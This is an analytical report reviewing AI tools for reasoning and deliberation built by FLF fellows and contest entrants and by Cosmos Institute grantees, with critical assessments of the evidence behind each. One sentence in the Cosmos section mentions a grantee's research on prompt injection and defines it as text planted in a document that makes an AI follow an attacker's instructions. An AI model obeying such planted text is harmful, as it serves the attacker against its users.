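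Ingestion turns sources into separate claims. It records who made each claim, when and in what context, and identifies when several sources make the same claim in different words. Structure then connects the claims, showing which ones people use to support others and which sub-question each person is addressing. Assessment is about what to believe or look into next. It includes finding the most important disagreements, pointing out missing evidence, and separating what a debate settled from what it only appeared to settle.

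An invented example from the egg case shows why the middle layer is difficult. One article claims that "an egg a day is safe", and another that "an egg a day does not raise the risk of heart disease in healthy adults". A tool should record that the second claim covers only one disease and one group of people, rather than merge the two and count them as agreement. Evidence about people with diabetes, for example, might contradict the first claim but not the second. FLF specifically asked for ways to represent claims that are "similar but not identical".

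The division could save a lot of repeated work. Two people with opposite views about COVID's origin could share one collection of sources and one map of the arguments, then assess them separately. When new evidence appeared, somebody could add it once for both of them.

This only works if people with opposite views accept the shared part, and that is less certain. Deciding that two claims are the same, or that a study supports a conclusion, takes judgment. A map can be unfair even if every statement in it is true, for instance if it splits one side's case into twenty small points and leaves the other side's as one. FLF seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when it asked how a common format could avoid flattening the underlying material.

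The contest prompted at least some new work on the first layer. *Auditable claim extraction and comparison of claims across scientific literature*, a fundraising page on Manifund, describes an AI tool that extracts claims from research so that experts can reason over them. One of its makers heard about an "AI epistemics competition" while taking an AI safety course, and the team launched the project in June 2026. The team doesn't name the competition, but the timing and description fit FLF's. They had an early prototype and wanted money to refine it, and they saw journalists and policy analysts as possible later users.

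### HowTruthful, a $5,000 winner

Each page of Bruce Lewis's site HowTruthful shows one statement, a five-point scale for rating how true it is, and a short list of arguments for and against it. Each argument is also a statement with its own rating and page, so someone who doubts a claim can keep clicking through the arguments until they reach one they feel able to judge.

Lewis had always rejected adding AI, believing that people should make the final judgment about what is true. The contest's three layers suggested a compromise in which AI could do the ingestion and structuring under supervision, and only people would do the assessment.

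People usually explain their views in essays or videos, but HowTruthful needs separate statements that each make sense alone. Someone arguing that the sky is blue has to enter "The sky looks blue" rather than "It looks blue", because a reader who arrives at the statement's own page won't know what "it" is. Questions have to become claims, and each claim has to go under the one it supports or opposes. Lewis's entry was a set of instructions, or "skills", that let a user's own AI agent do this work on documents and YouTube videos. The agent links each statement from a video to the moment when the speaker made it, so checking a quotation takes seconds. The user then imports the result into HowTruthful.

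In the entry, *Copy of my FLF epistemic case study competition*, Lewis called HowTruthful a tool for making reasoning "easy to scrutinize" and warned the judges to expect a learning curve. Lewis also noted that argument maps are about 200 years old and that people have made them by hand on paper for most of that time.

In the last step, Squaretable calculates a total from the parts, so users can see exactly how the answer follows but may trust the number too much. HowTruthful instead leaves users to weigh the arguments themselves. This protects their judgment, which the Cosmos Institute would presumably like, but someone can rate every objection as true and still give the original claim five out of five. Users also do all the rating, but the AI influences which arguments they rate. Lewis lets them override it, which helps more with a badly worded argument than with a missing one.

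FLF's judges gave the entry $5,000, the smallest prize, and classed it as "Promising". According to the verdict Lewis quotes, they disagreed about the interface. Some found its minimalism charming and thought it struck a good balance on usefulness. They wanted "a bit more meat on the backend", which might turn a personal tool into one that many people could use together.

Lewis took this as confirmation that the interface matters most, since the judges wrote more about it than about the AI skills. That reading is generous, because the contest was about using AI to investigate hard questions, and the judges may have written less about the skills because they found them less interesting. Their suggestion also relates to FLF's main hope, that one person's investigation would help the next person, but the entry worked only with private opinions, which stay on the user's device.

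Lewis has since worked on this. Users who pay $10 a year can now publish an opinion and its whole tree of arguments with one click, and others can start from that tree and change the ratings. Lewis also credits the contest with a better description of the tool and a group of people to discuss it with, some of whom kept improving their own entries after the contest ended. Lewis had wondered whether anybody else cared, so this may have been worth more than the money. But this is one winner's account, and people who spent six weeks on an entry and won nothing might describe the contest differently.

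### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Judges are good at telling whether a tool runs, whether its method is clear and whether they would like to use it. Hadfield's missing demo was a fair reason to mark the project down, and Chen's doubts about the Manifund screener are somewhat credible because he knew the projects it was scoring.

But a prize combines these judgments, and outsiders can't separate them. Stuhlmüller said he needed the Manifund screener, but it didn't win, while Squaretable won despite its maker's doubts about the output. FLF's judges said they were divided about HowTruthful's interface and called this "a theme", which suggests that they disagreed about other entries too. A $5,000 prize could mean that every judge was mildly impressed, or that a few loved the entry and the rest didn't, which would lead to different predictions about who would use it. Publishing each judge's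 score would show which was true.

FLF's *Judging Criteria* list several models of good investigation. Elisabeth Bik finds manipulated images in scientific papers, the Data Colada blog has exposed fraudulent datasets, and Examine.com grades the evidence on food supplements and revises its views when new trials appear. People trust this work largely because others have checked it over several years and found that it held up, and a panel can't provide that kind of record a few weeks after a deadline.

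The judges of the COVID debate had far more to go on than FLF's contest judges, who had about ten pages per entry and whatever time they spent trying the tool. The debate judges heard 15 hours of argument on a single question, had relevant expertise, and agreed with each other. FLF still didn't treat their decision as final, because the evidence kept changing and the material remained too hard for anyone else to navigate. FLF plans to use the contest results itself, so its staff's continued use of any winning tool to answer their own questions would be a better sign of the tool's value than its prize.

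## What the Future of Life Foundation's fellows built

Most of the evidence about the FLF fellows' projects comes from their own talks, demos, code and write-ups. Unlike the contest entrants, the fellows had no judges to score their work.

### About 30 people and 25 projects

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, divides the fellowship into three phases. Fellows first researched and discussed what to work on, then built prototypes, and finally polished their work and presented it at a demo day.

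The wiki reports 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. These are its own figures, not FLF's, and they are probably about right, though its lists include only 29 people and 25 projects. Of those projects, 23 had a demo-day talk. The other two are Updraft, a tool for group discussion, and Sentinel, a team that tracks global risks. "Project" is a loose term here, since one of the 23 talks was about how to govern worker-owned start-ups, not about an AI tool.

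Seven of the 29 people worked on two projects each, so some projects got only part of a fellow's twelve weeks. According to the wiki, the fellows came largely from networks close to effective altruism and the rationalist community. This is unsurprising, since FLF advertised on those communities' forums.

### Deliberation Markets: paying people for their reasons

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 32 cents, the price implies a 32% chance of the event, but it doesn't show why traders believe this. In Siddarth Srinivasan's Deliberation Markets, participants write down their reasons instead of trading contracts, and language models turn those reasons into a probability.

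In *Tell Me Why* (2025), Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues explain why sharing reasons could work better than sharing probabilities alone. Suppose two experts each have one unit of evidence that an event will happen, and half of what they know is the same. Together they have 1.5 units. Someone who sees only their two probabilities can't tell which part they share. Adding the evidence would count the shared half twice, and in the paper's model even the best discount recovers only about 1.33 units on average. If the experts give their reasons, a listener can spot the overlap and use all 1.5 units.

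The gap can grow with more experts. In this example, probabilities alone never add up to more than two units of evidence, however many experts report them. When experts give their reasons, the total reaches two units sooner and can exceed that if later experts keep bringing enough new information.

The paper's mechanism for collecting reasons has three steps:

1. An expert reads all the earlier reports, then submits a probability and the reasons for it.
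2. A supervisor with no private information reads the report and updates an overall probability.
3. Once the outcome is known, each expert receives a payment based on how much their report improved the supervisor's probability. The supervisor earns more for being accurate at every step.

The supervisor also has to commit in advance to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. Otherwise, a supervisor who trusts the experts would accept a number alone, and an expert could save effort by sending only that. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the supervisor makes this commitment and the pay covers the effort of writing, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by doing something else while everyone else stays honest.

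The proof protects less against false reasons than against false probabilities, because an expert could invent a reason that leads to the same probability and earn the same reward. The paper suggests adding a reward for the accuracy of later predictions, since only true reasons help later experts.

According to Longterm Wiki, a single well-reasoned argument at demo day moved the market from 32% to 65%. Under the paper's rule, the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability the market gave to the actual outcome. If the event happened, the argument's writer would gain ln(0.65 ÷ 0.32), or about 0.71 units. If it didn't, the writer would lose ln(0.68 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.66 units. Anyone who thought the true chance was above 48% would expect to profit from the move.

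They would do better by not overselling, though. Someone who thought the true chance was 50% would expect to earn about three times as much from an argument that moved the market only to 50%. This is attractive because in most public debates people lose nothing by being too persuasive.

The demonstration shows that the software works from end to end and that the price responds to what people write. One argument can't show that the quality of explanations drives the predictions, although the wiki says the demonstration does. The argument multiplied the odds by nearly four, which is a lot for one argument, and a fluent one built on an invented fact might have moved the price just as far. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the supervisor reasons correctly about the reports, and a language model may not.

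A visitor to the demo could test this in a few minutes by submitting the same argument twice in different words. The whole reason for collecting explanations is to let the model recognize overlap, and if it can, the second version should barely move the price. The visitor could then try a confident argument with a false premise. People who demonstrate their own tools usually choose the question, the input and the run, so the audience sees what the tool can do but can't tell how often it succeeds.

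Even a version that passed these tests would exclude some useful information. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets* that people who can't put their reasons into words can't trade on belief alone. Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The paper proposes a market that accepts beliefs, evidence or both. Yiling Chen, who advises Srinivasan at Harvard, is an author of both papers, so the critique isn't fully independent.

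### Deep Future: scenario planning in fifteen minutes

In *Deep Future*, Gordon Brander describes an AI agent that produces a scenario-planning analysis in about 15 minutes, work that usually takes a group several days. Scenario planning grew out of Cold War work by the US military and RAND, a research organisation. Planners describe several possible futures and look for actions that would hold up in most of them, because a plan that depends on one forecast fails when the forecast is wrong.

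Brander divides the process into seven stages:

1. Choose a question and a timeframe. At demo day the question was how AI agents will transform the web by 2030.
2. List the forces that are already causing change, such as new technology or population trends, and the main actors. The agent found 38 forces for the demo question.
3. Work out how the forces affect each other, and rank them by impact and uncertainty.
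4. Pick a few forces that are both important and uncertain, and combine them into at least four scenarios.
5. Describe each scenario in detail, including how people might behave in it.
6. Choose early warning signs that would show which scenario is arriving.
7. Look for strategies that work across the scenarios, and make contingency plans.

Planners often do the fourth stage by drawing a two-by-two grid. For the demo question, a planner might ask whether websites will let AI agents in, and whether people will trust agents with their money. Two answers to each question give four futures. In one, people want agents to shop for them, but most shops block the agents.

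That stage matters because the choice of forces determines which futures anyone considers. With 38 forces, there are 703 possible pairs. An experienced facilitator would get a group to argue about which pair to use, but somebody who wants a report in 15 minutes will probably accept the agent's choice.

Brander thinks the results are not as good as an experienced facilitator's, but that the speed is still valuable because people could apply the method to far more questions. That seems right for questions that nobody would have spent several days on. But if a decision is important enough to justify a workshop, saving a few days is a poor reason to accept a worse analysis.

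People may also benefit from doing scenario planning themselves. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that automating it would deprive senior people of the training that keeps the future effects of their decisions in mind. The person who replied agreed that tools should help people do much more scenario planning instead of handing them finished scenarios, and said Brander had a similar view. Brander most likes how the method changes one's understanding of the present. The prototype can guide users through the stages, so it could support either approach, but promising a finished analysis over a cup of coffee encourages people to skip the thinking.

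When Brander published the write-up, Deep Future was a working prototype with a waiting list and a limited number of "founding partners". In a later post, *deep future on the orthogonal bet*, Brander calls it an engine that stress-tests strategies against simulated futures. One model may generate all of these futures, though, and if none of them includes a bank run, the test will not show that a strategy would fail in one.

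### Chord, Updraft and Pivotal: helping groups decide

Alex Bleakley's Chord uses an AI to organise parallel conversations among the people in a meeting. It had an online demo. Only one person can usefully speak at a time in an ordinary meeting, so ten people in an hour get six minutes each on average. With parallel conversations, everyone could contribute for most of the hour. The hard part of any such design is carrying points from one conversation to another. If the AI drops an objection that only one person raised, the others may never learn of it, whereas in an ordinary meeting they would have heard it.

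Robert Gordon's Updraft puts the discussion on a shared canvas, where people and an AI arrange ideas, group similar ones and develop them together in real time. This makes some mistakes easier to catch, because participants can see where the AI has put their idea and move it. Updraft had a website and was one of several connected experiments, including the tools Winnow and Prune.

Pivotal, by Anand Shah, Parker Whitfill, Kai Sandbrink and Ben Sklaroff, coordinates several AI agents to help with the work around meetings. The agents connect to a team's existing software and help with scheduling, action items and keeping track of what the organisation knows. Pivotal's code is public on GitHub, so outsiders can check how it works.

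Longterm Wiki reports no users or tests for any of the three. The obvious way to test Chord and Updraft is to give similar groups the same problem, some with the tool and some without, and compare their decisions and how long they took. Pivotal is easier to evaluate because a team can see whether people finish their action items. It also seems the hardest of the three to justify funding with charitable money, because many companies would pay for good scheduling and follow-up.

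### The Society Library and an argument mapper: laying out disputes

Jamie Joyce's organisation, the Society Library, built a semi-automated pipeline that processes information about complicated government events. It produced an intelligence report of more than 600 pages that sets out several viewpoints. Joyce was also studying whether such structured collections could serve as benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for truth-seeking in language models.

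The report's length shows that the pipeline can handle a lot of material, but not that readers can rely on the result, and few people will read 600 pages to check. Somebody could check its accuracy by tracing 100 randomly chosen claims to their sources. Finding missing viewpoints would be harder, and would probably require asking people on each side whether the report gave their best arguments. It would also help to know how much of the work people did by hand, because "semi-automated" could mean that the pipeline saves 20% of the labour or 90%.

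Matthew Brooks, Emma Kumleben and Niki Dupuis used language models to study public debate about AI. They wanted to map the range of opinion and detect where it was polarising, and they built a semi-automated argument mapper. A mapper like this does much of what FLF's contest later called the structure layer, so it faces the same problem of deciding when two people are making the same argument. It also has to separate how many people hold a view from how often they post about it, because ten accounts that post every day can easily look like widespread support.

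Both projects had produced something by the time of the wiki's account, but it gives no accuracy figures for either.

### Confidence Interval: asking questions instead of answering them

Vaughn Tan teaches at universities and advises governments and companies on strategy. In the slides for *Confidence Interval* (2025), Tan argues that people are getting worse at reasoning about subjective questions, whose answers depend partly on a person's values, and that AI tools are speeding up the decline. Tan's example of the damage is Boeing's 737 MAX. Different parts of the company had conflicting ideas of "good performance", such as making more aircraft, complying with rules or keeping production costs down.

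Confidence Interval is a web app that helps students turn a thin argument into a well-developed one in about 15 minutes. It breaks the reasoning into explicit steps and uses AI only as a "Socratic mirror", which reflects students' arguments back to them and leaves the judgments to them. Suppose a student writes that a city should build a tram line because it would be good for residents. A tool of this kind might ask which residents the student has in mind, what "good" means for them, and whether the argument would still hold if bus fares had to rise.

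The AI's questions can still influence the result, but a student can notice and reject a leading question more easily than a bias in a finished essay.

Tan had more evidence than most of the fellows. Over 95% of the 44 people from educational institutions who tested the app wanted their institution to provide it. Feedback from students and instructors suggested that it saved instructors about an hour per student and each student about 45 minutes. If so, a teacher with 30 students would save about 30 hours.

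These are testers' impressions, however, and wanting free access to a tool is weak evidence that it is useful. Testers also said their arguments improved a lot. This is the most important claim and the easiest to check properly, because teachers could mark arguments without knowing which students had used the app.

The best comparison would be with Tan's earlier pen-and-paper version of the method, which Tan tried with real teams working on strategy for public utilities and economic development. The teams liked it so much that they copied the test materials for their own use. This is better evidence than a survey answer, since people rarely copy something they don't intend to use. But it also raises the possibility that most of the benefit comes from the questions and little from the AI. The app's main advantage may be that students can use it without Tan present.

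### Negotiation Station: a mediator both sides might trust

Kai Sandbrink's Negotiation Station concerns AI tools that could act as trusted mediators in high-stakes talks between countries or companies. For example, a seller might accept as little as $8 million and a buyer might pay up to $10 million. If each side bluffs about its limit, they may miss a deal that would have helped both. A mediator who knew both limits could tell them a deal was possible without revealing either number.

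An AI mediator could do this cheaply and consider many more combinations of terms than a person could. But each side would still have a reason to exaggerate to the mediator, and would want to know who built the model, who could read its records and whether it favoured the other side. Governments would be especially reluctant to share secrets with a foreign company's model. A persuasive demo would not resolve these problems, so the project would need tests in which skilled negotiators try to deceive the mediator or extract the other side's secrets from it.

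Longterm Wiki lists a demo-day talk for Negotiation Station but no software, paper or users, so it is safest to count it as an idea.

### How far the projects had got

The table sorts all 25 projects by what the wiki and the fellows' own pages describe.

| What there was to show | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A talk or a description | 9 | Negotiation Station, Collective Agency, Future Visions Hub, AI Policy Simulation, Agent Strategy Arena, RiskWatch, Virtuous, Worker-Owned Startups, Tools for Sensemaking |
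| Something built or produced, with no count of outside users | 12 | Deliberation Markets, Deep Future, Chord, Pivotal, Updraft, Society Library, the argument mapper, Sentinel, Open Note Network, Evidentry, Epistemic Evals, AI for the Epistemic Commons |
| Something built or produced, with a count of outside users, participants or views | 4 | Confidence Interval, Polis 2.0, DeliberationBench, the AI writer of Community Notes |

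The projects in the middle row vary widely. Deliberation Markets had a demo and a paper, while Evidentry had a website. Agita Pasaribu designed it to help survivors, platforms and regulators verify AI-generated intimate images and get them taken down. According to the wiki, Evidentry cuts removal time from days to minutes. That would matter a great deal to the people in the images, but the wiki doesn't give the number of removals behind this figure.

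The counts could be wrong in either direction. Some of the nine projects in the first row may have shown working software during their talks. The wiki's editors last updated the page in February 2026, four months after the program ended, so some of the other 16 may have had less to show at the time of the talks.

Even so, 16 of 25 is a good result for twelve weeks, especially since the program began with a phase for choosing what to build. The first row also includes work that didn't aim to produce software. Blake Borgeson's Collective Agency, for example, is a framework for how AI could support people at each phase of working together, and it argues that many good ideas about group decisions are ready to be turned into technology. If another fellow builds one of them, Borgeson's talk may have been more useful than a prototype would have been.

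### Projects that began before the fellowship

At least five of the 25 projects built on work that fellows had already started. Nuño Sempere had founded Sentinel, Joyce brought the Society Library, and Colin Megill had created Polis. Tan had worked on the decline in subjective reasoning for three years and had been testing remedies since late 2024. Srinivasan had been researching prediction markets since at least 2023, and Srinivasan's team had published its mechanism in February 2025, five months before the fellowship began.

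FLF attracted people who had already spent years on these problems, which is a good sign about how it selected fellows. But two of the four projects in the table's last row, Polis 2.0 and Confidence Interval, had a head start, so the table partly reflects how long people had been working before they arrived.

For these projects, FLF can fairly claim credit for what changed during the twelve weeks. Tan says that after the pen-and-paper trials, FLF paid for final testing and a self-service version with AI. FLF's most likely contribution to Deliberation Markets is the step from a mathematical proof to a demo in which a language model does the supervisor's job. Its contribution is harder to judge for Sentinel and the Society Library, which might have built much the same things with other funding. FLF has a stronger claim to credit for Deep Future, because Brander had been working on it for only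 a couple of months when the write-up appeared, and says FLF supported the research.

The wiki estimates that the program cost $1 million to $2 million, or $40,000 to $80,000 for each of the 25 projects. That average is misleading because it counts an improvement to an established tool the same as a tool built from scratch. A record of what each project could do on 14 July and on 3 October would allow a much fairer estimate of what FLF's money bought.

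## What Cosmos Institute grantees proposed and built

Cosmos has announced about 185 projects since 2024, roughly seven times as many as FLF's fellows worked on. It introduced most of them with a single line about what the grantees proposed, which is a poor guide to what they built because grantees change course.

The Cosmos Institute now showcases research by a grantee named Jasmine on prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. The two Jasmines in its cohort lists both appear in *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, one with an AI librarian and the other with a writing tool. Neither proposal mentions prompt injection.

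Other grantees stayed closer to their plans. Kasey Klimes proposed an AI tool to guide people through ambitious personal projects and built one called Campus. Cheng-Wei Hu proposed turning arguments into simulations and diagrams. Hu's Thought Refractor converts a text into flowcharts, timelines, concept maps and other visuals, but Cosmos's description doesn't include simulations. Caitlin Morris planned AI systems to help online students form social connections and built MoSaIC, which assesses how people learn together.

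### The cohorts

| When | Group | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First cohort | 19 |
| After the November 2024 deadline | Second cohort | 25 |
| August 2025 | First truth-seeking cohort | 27 |
| August 2025 | General and Oxford seminar grants | 14 |
| After the August 2025 deadline | Second truth-seeking cohort and general grants | 20 |
| Summer 2026 | Autonomy, truth-seeking and Oxford seminar grants | 80 |

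The early rounds funded a lot of writing and discussion. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* lists podcast episodes on political philosophy, a survey of attitudes to AI, and essays by the editor of The New Atlantis. By August 2025, all 27 projects in the first truth-seeking cohort were software or research on AI. The Cosmos Institute's *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025) announced 14 more projects that month, including a website that summarises parliamentary debates and a study of how AI affects critical thinking in universities.

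In its next announcement, *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, the Cosmos Institute introduced "24 more builders", who had 20 projects between them. Only 14 of those projects were in the truth-seeking track. Cosmos says it chose both truth-seeking cohorts from "hundreds of applications", which would make the grants fairly competitive, but it gives no exact number.

### The 80 projects of 2026

The 2026 cohort has 40 projects on autonomy, 33 on truth-seeking and seven that grew out of an Oxford seminar on philosophy and AI. The table sorts them by what the Cosmos Institute says each one will deliver. Tools are projects that people would use in their work or daily life. Tests of AI would produce findings about how AI systems behave, and studies of people would do the same for how people think or act. Software that mainly catches models' faults counts as a test, and a prototype whose stated purpose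 is an experiment on people counts as a study.

| | Autonomy | Truth-seeking | Oxford seminar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for users | 22 | 9 | 1 | 32 |
| Benchmarks, audits and other tests of AI | 9 | 16 | 2 | 27 |
| Studies of people | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 7 | 80 |

Six of the seven "other" projects train or compress AI models, and the seventh searches for unattributed translations of early modern philosophy. About a dozen projects are borderline. For instance, the Confabulation Detector flags the unsupported parts of an AI answer, so it could easily become an everyday tool.

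The 22 tools in the autonomy track show more concretely what Cosmos means by preserving autonomy. Seven make users do some of the thinking themselves. Kristine Pashin's Benchcraft, a laboratory notebook, requires a scientist's own judgment before it offers an AI interpretation, and David Hurley's Viva makes people defend their ideas aloud. Six give users more control over an AI, such as a dashboard for editing what it remembers about them. Five help people record or return to their own thoughts and memories, and the other four help them check or contest work that involves AI.

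People can use AI, and even let it help with some mental tasks, while preserving their autonomy. Wazeer Zulfikar's Memory Anchors is a wearable device that helps elderly people remember social interactions. It does some of their remembering for them, which concerns Cosmos much less than AI taking over their judgment.

Three grantees are working on which of a person's conflicting wishes an AI should respect. Someone may say they want to learn to write well and still ask a chatbot for a finished essay every night. William Fang's Hold Me To It lets students set limits on their AI use in advance, which favours the wish they had when they set them. The other two are testing which kind of wish AI models favour. Farrell Gregory is comparing users' stated values with their habits, and Junior Okoroafor is building a benchmark for people's preferences about their own preferences.

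Autonomy is a capacity of people, but only seven of the 40 autonomy projects mainly measure people, which is a weakness in the mix. Some of the toolmakers may run their own user tests, but 22 tools is a lot to build before anyone has a good way to tell whether such tools work. Kolento Hou's grant, for a planned assessment of whether people direct an AI or defer to it, could be one of the more valuable ones because the other toolmakers could use the assessment too.

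### Authorship AI: a coach that holds back

Ross Matican, a former reporter, wanted a writing assistant that would make people better at writing instead of doing it for them. The first version was an open-source word processor with an AI sidebar. It used a long system prompt instructing Anthropic's Claude to watch for signs of dependence and withhold help when the user relied on it too much. In *Authorship AI*, Matican says this worked, but after months of tinkering he began to worry that it was only a very good prompt. A Cosmos adviser encouraged him to try something more ambitious.

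The second version came out of a conversation with Roger Thompson, who directs writing programs at Arizona State University. Thompson argued that most teaching mixes up three skills: fitting a message to its audience, justifying claims, and sounding like oneself. Matican trained a separate AI coach for each, using a small model from the French company Mistral.

The Reasoning Coach only asks questions. A user who types "What should I write?" gets back "What claim are you trying to make?" If the user relies on one source, the coach asks what someone who disagrees would point to. The Voice Coach detects habits such as hedging or repetition and asks whether they are intentional. The Audience Coach asks who the readers are and what tone suits them. All three run at once, and the software combines their comments into one response.

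Matican calls this "constitutional withholding". Anthropic's constitutional method trains a model to follow written principles, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. Matican's coaches withhold useful help when it might stop the user from learning.

Matican also says that the Reasoning Coach can't give answers, which is probably too strong. Extra training makes a model much less likely to write the essay, but the model still can, and a determined student may find a way to make it do so. The student can also open ChatGPT in another tab. A tool like this therefore suits people who already want to do their own thinking and need help sticking to it, or classrooms where a teacher controls which tools students use.

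The prototype covers about half of the original plan. Matican left the browser extension and a connection to the user's wider writing for later. The software also starts afresh each session, so it can't yet detect when a new draft sounds less like the user than last month's did. The next version is supposed to pick out only the one to three most important comments. That would be easier to use, but the AI would be judging what matters most in a draft.

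Matican reports that early users made more nuanced claims and began to notice their own habits, but does not say how many users there were or what the comparison was. A university had shown "soft interest" in a 2026 pilot comparing students who used Authorship with students who used ordinary chatbots. This is the right comparison, and it would be most informative if the students then wrote something without AI, because the coach is supposed to leave them with a skill.

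### Consider: ten minutes with an opponent

Authorship leaves users to make their own arguments, while Consider, a tool from the Design Bioethics Laboratory at Oxford, gives them the other side's. The team built Consider for moral disagreements so sensitive that people avoid discussing them even with those who might agree.

The Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes a session in which the user picks a topic and states an opinion. The AI asks clarifying questions, and the two agree on a summary of the user's view. The user then chooses how disagreeable the AI should be and argues with it for ten minutes. Afterwards, the AI gives feedback on the user's moral beliefs and on where the two sides agreed.

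The summary is a good design choice. Arguments often go wrong because each side attacks a position the other doesn't hold, and an agreed summary makes that less likely. It also gives users a first chance to notice that their view is vaguer than they thought.

The team discussed Consider with 16 experts from fields including philosophy and psychology. Even the experts instinctively tried to beat the AI instead of using it to reflect. That isn't surprising, since a timed argument against an opponent with adjustable disagreeableness is much like a contest. The team could try asking users to finish by stating the best argument against their own position, which is hard to do while trying to win.

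The experts also asked whether encountering disagreement leads people to revise their beliefs, and how to stop the tool from replacing human conversation. Replacing conversation seems less of a worry for topics people weren't discussing anyway, provided some of those people go on to talk to a person.

### Replication Radar and the missing map of claims

Several grantees have proposed software that maps the evidence for and against a claim. Ben Harris's Bridge is a search engine for evidence and counter-claims. Sergey Shkolnikov's Sextant would show whether a claim is corroborated, contested or rests on a single source. Arjun Raj wants to map contested evidence in graphs that guide AI systems doing science. Cosmos describes each project in about a line, so this report treats them as proposals.

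The closest project with a working version is Rhea Karty's Replication Radar, which maps scientific papers instead of claims. Karty wants to spot trouble in a whole field before researchers find that its results don't replicate. The software reads papers, stores the links between them as a graph and gives each paper a score. It looks for warning signs such as small samples, bursts of citations, groups of authors who mainly cite each other, and papers that still rely on retracted work.

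In Karty's test, the software used only data from before psychology's replication crisis and picked out most of the papers later involved in it. This is encouraging, but a program that flagged every psychology paper would have caught all of them, so the result means little without the number of sound papers Karty's software also flagged. Karty also had the advantage of hindsight, since researchers now pay attention to small samples partly because of what happened in psychology. A much more impressive test would be for Karty to publish a list of suspect papers in a field that has not had its crisis yet, and for other people to then try to replicate them. AI research is an obvious candidate, since Cosmos suggests it may be next.

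Replication Radar takes nearly the opposite approach to the retraction detector from the 2025 hackathon, which looked only at a paper's contents. The two should make different mistakes, so a paper flagged by both would deserve a closer look. Replication Radar is more likely to be unfair to small new fields, where a few authors cite each other because nobody else works on the subject, and it would probably give AI for human reasoning a bad score.

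Karty plans to move from papers to concepts, such as the theories and effects a discipline relies on. That would bring it closer to a map of claims, but the software would have to recognise when two papers are about the same effect, which is much harder than following citations.

### TLM-1: a language model with a calendar

Most language models learn from text from many years without explicit information about when it was written. Brandon Duderstadt's TLM-1, trained on American English from 1990 to 2019, learns to predict both a document's contents and its year.

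Because the model connects words with years, it can estimate when a document was written or how people would have used a word at a given date. The use of "cell", for instance, shifts from biology towards telephones over the period. This could help readers of old sources notice when a familiar word used to mean something slightly different. The model is more a research instrument than a tool for the public, and it can't show how English has changed since chatbots became common. In the 2026 cohort, Duderstadt won another grant for a model that traces how beliefs and phrases spread online.

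### The Free Speech Ledger: auditing how models treat contested speech

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's project in the 2026 cohort is a signed public ledger of how AI models treat lawful but contested speech. It resembles one of FIRE's original suggestions, a tamper-proof record of AI answers.

Calvet-Bademunt had already helped lead an audit of this kind for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The audit, *That Violates My Policies*, ranked six jurisdictions on how well their AI laws protect expression and tested whether eight popular chatbots would engage with controversial but lawful prompts. Calvet-Bademunt told The Future of Free Speech that some models were starting to engage with such prompts instead of evading them.

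An audit like that goes out of date when a company updates its model, but a ledger can keep adding new entries. Each entry would presumably hold the prompt, the answer, the model and the date, with a digital signature that stops matching if anyone edits the entry. The signature can't show that the auditor picked fair prompts or recorded every answer, so readers would still have to trust the auditor on those points or rerun the prompts themselves.

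They would need to run each prompt many times, because models don't always give the same answer. Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times to argue for a policy and ten times to argue against it, and it complies nine times in one case and four in the other. Even if the model treated both requests alike, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. An auditor who tested 100 policies this way would expect about five false findings of bias, and could publicize them as if they were real.

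Counting refusals also misses some kinds of bias. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from five companies and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. A model could answer every prompt in a refusal test and still criticise those governments less. TruthLens, an earlier grantee's project, compares the answers of different models to look for censorship. This would help reveal a gap in one company's model, but not one that all the models share.

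The auditor also has to decide which country's law defines "lawful" speech, since some statements are legal in the United States and illegal in Germany. A ledger that recorded the answers separately for each country would be more useful than one with a single score.

### Are there too many small bets?

In a comment on the 2026 announcement, one reader listed eight of the projects, including Sextant and two others that deal with evidence for claims, as parts of the same infrastructure. The reader was enthusiastic but asked where the projects would all "eventually meet".

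The cohort includes two verifiable ledgers of AI answers, the Free Speech Ledger and Tewodros Berhanu's Anti Lethe Machine. If each team writes its own software and chooses its own format, Cosmos may end up with several half-finished versions of the same thing. Cosmos also has limited time to advise 80 projects and find out what became of them. At the middle of the usual range, 80 grants cost about $440,000. The same money would pay mid-range FLF stipends for about a dozen people, few enough for a funder to keep track of.

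One reply, based on the Emergent Ventures model, is that the funder is betting on people, and the project is partly a way to find out who is good. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 24th cohort* (2023) includes several awards for little more than "general career support" or development. Emergent Atlas, an unofficial directory, lists 1,082 grantees, and a program that large can do well even if most of its bets fail.

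Slower funders do miss people. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports funding 42 of 654 applications and turning some down because the evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. A funder can accept more uncertainty when a grant is only a few thousand dollars.

The arithmetic can favour small grants too. If each of the 80 grants has a 2% chance of leading to something important, Cosmos should expect between one and two successes. A dozen fellowships would each need about a 13% chance to match that. The extra time and money would have to make a person more than six times as likely to succeed, which is a lot to expect. These probabilities are invented, however, and the comparison would change for tools that nobody can build part-time.

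The claim about overlooked talent is only partly true of Cosmos. Its grantees include people in Abuja, Busan and Dothan, Alabama, whom a conventional funder might well have missed. But 21 of the 80 projects in 2026 have someone based in Oxford, Stanford or one of the two Cambridges, and earlier winners include Seth Lazar, a leading political philosopher who was already well known. Even well-known academics, though, may struggle to get money quickly for an odd idea.

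Betting on people also works only if the funder keeps funding the good ones. Cosmos does this at least sometimes. Duderstadt and the Oxford researcher Hunar Batra both received further grants, and Priori's maker became a Cosmos fellow. Other funders can also support the same people. Gordon Brander, who built Deep Future as an FLF fellow, is also a Cosmos grantee, and DeliberationBench appears on both programs' lists.

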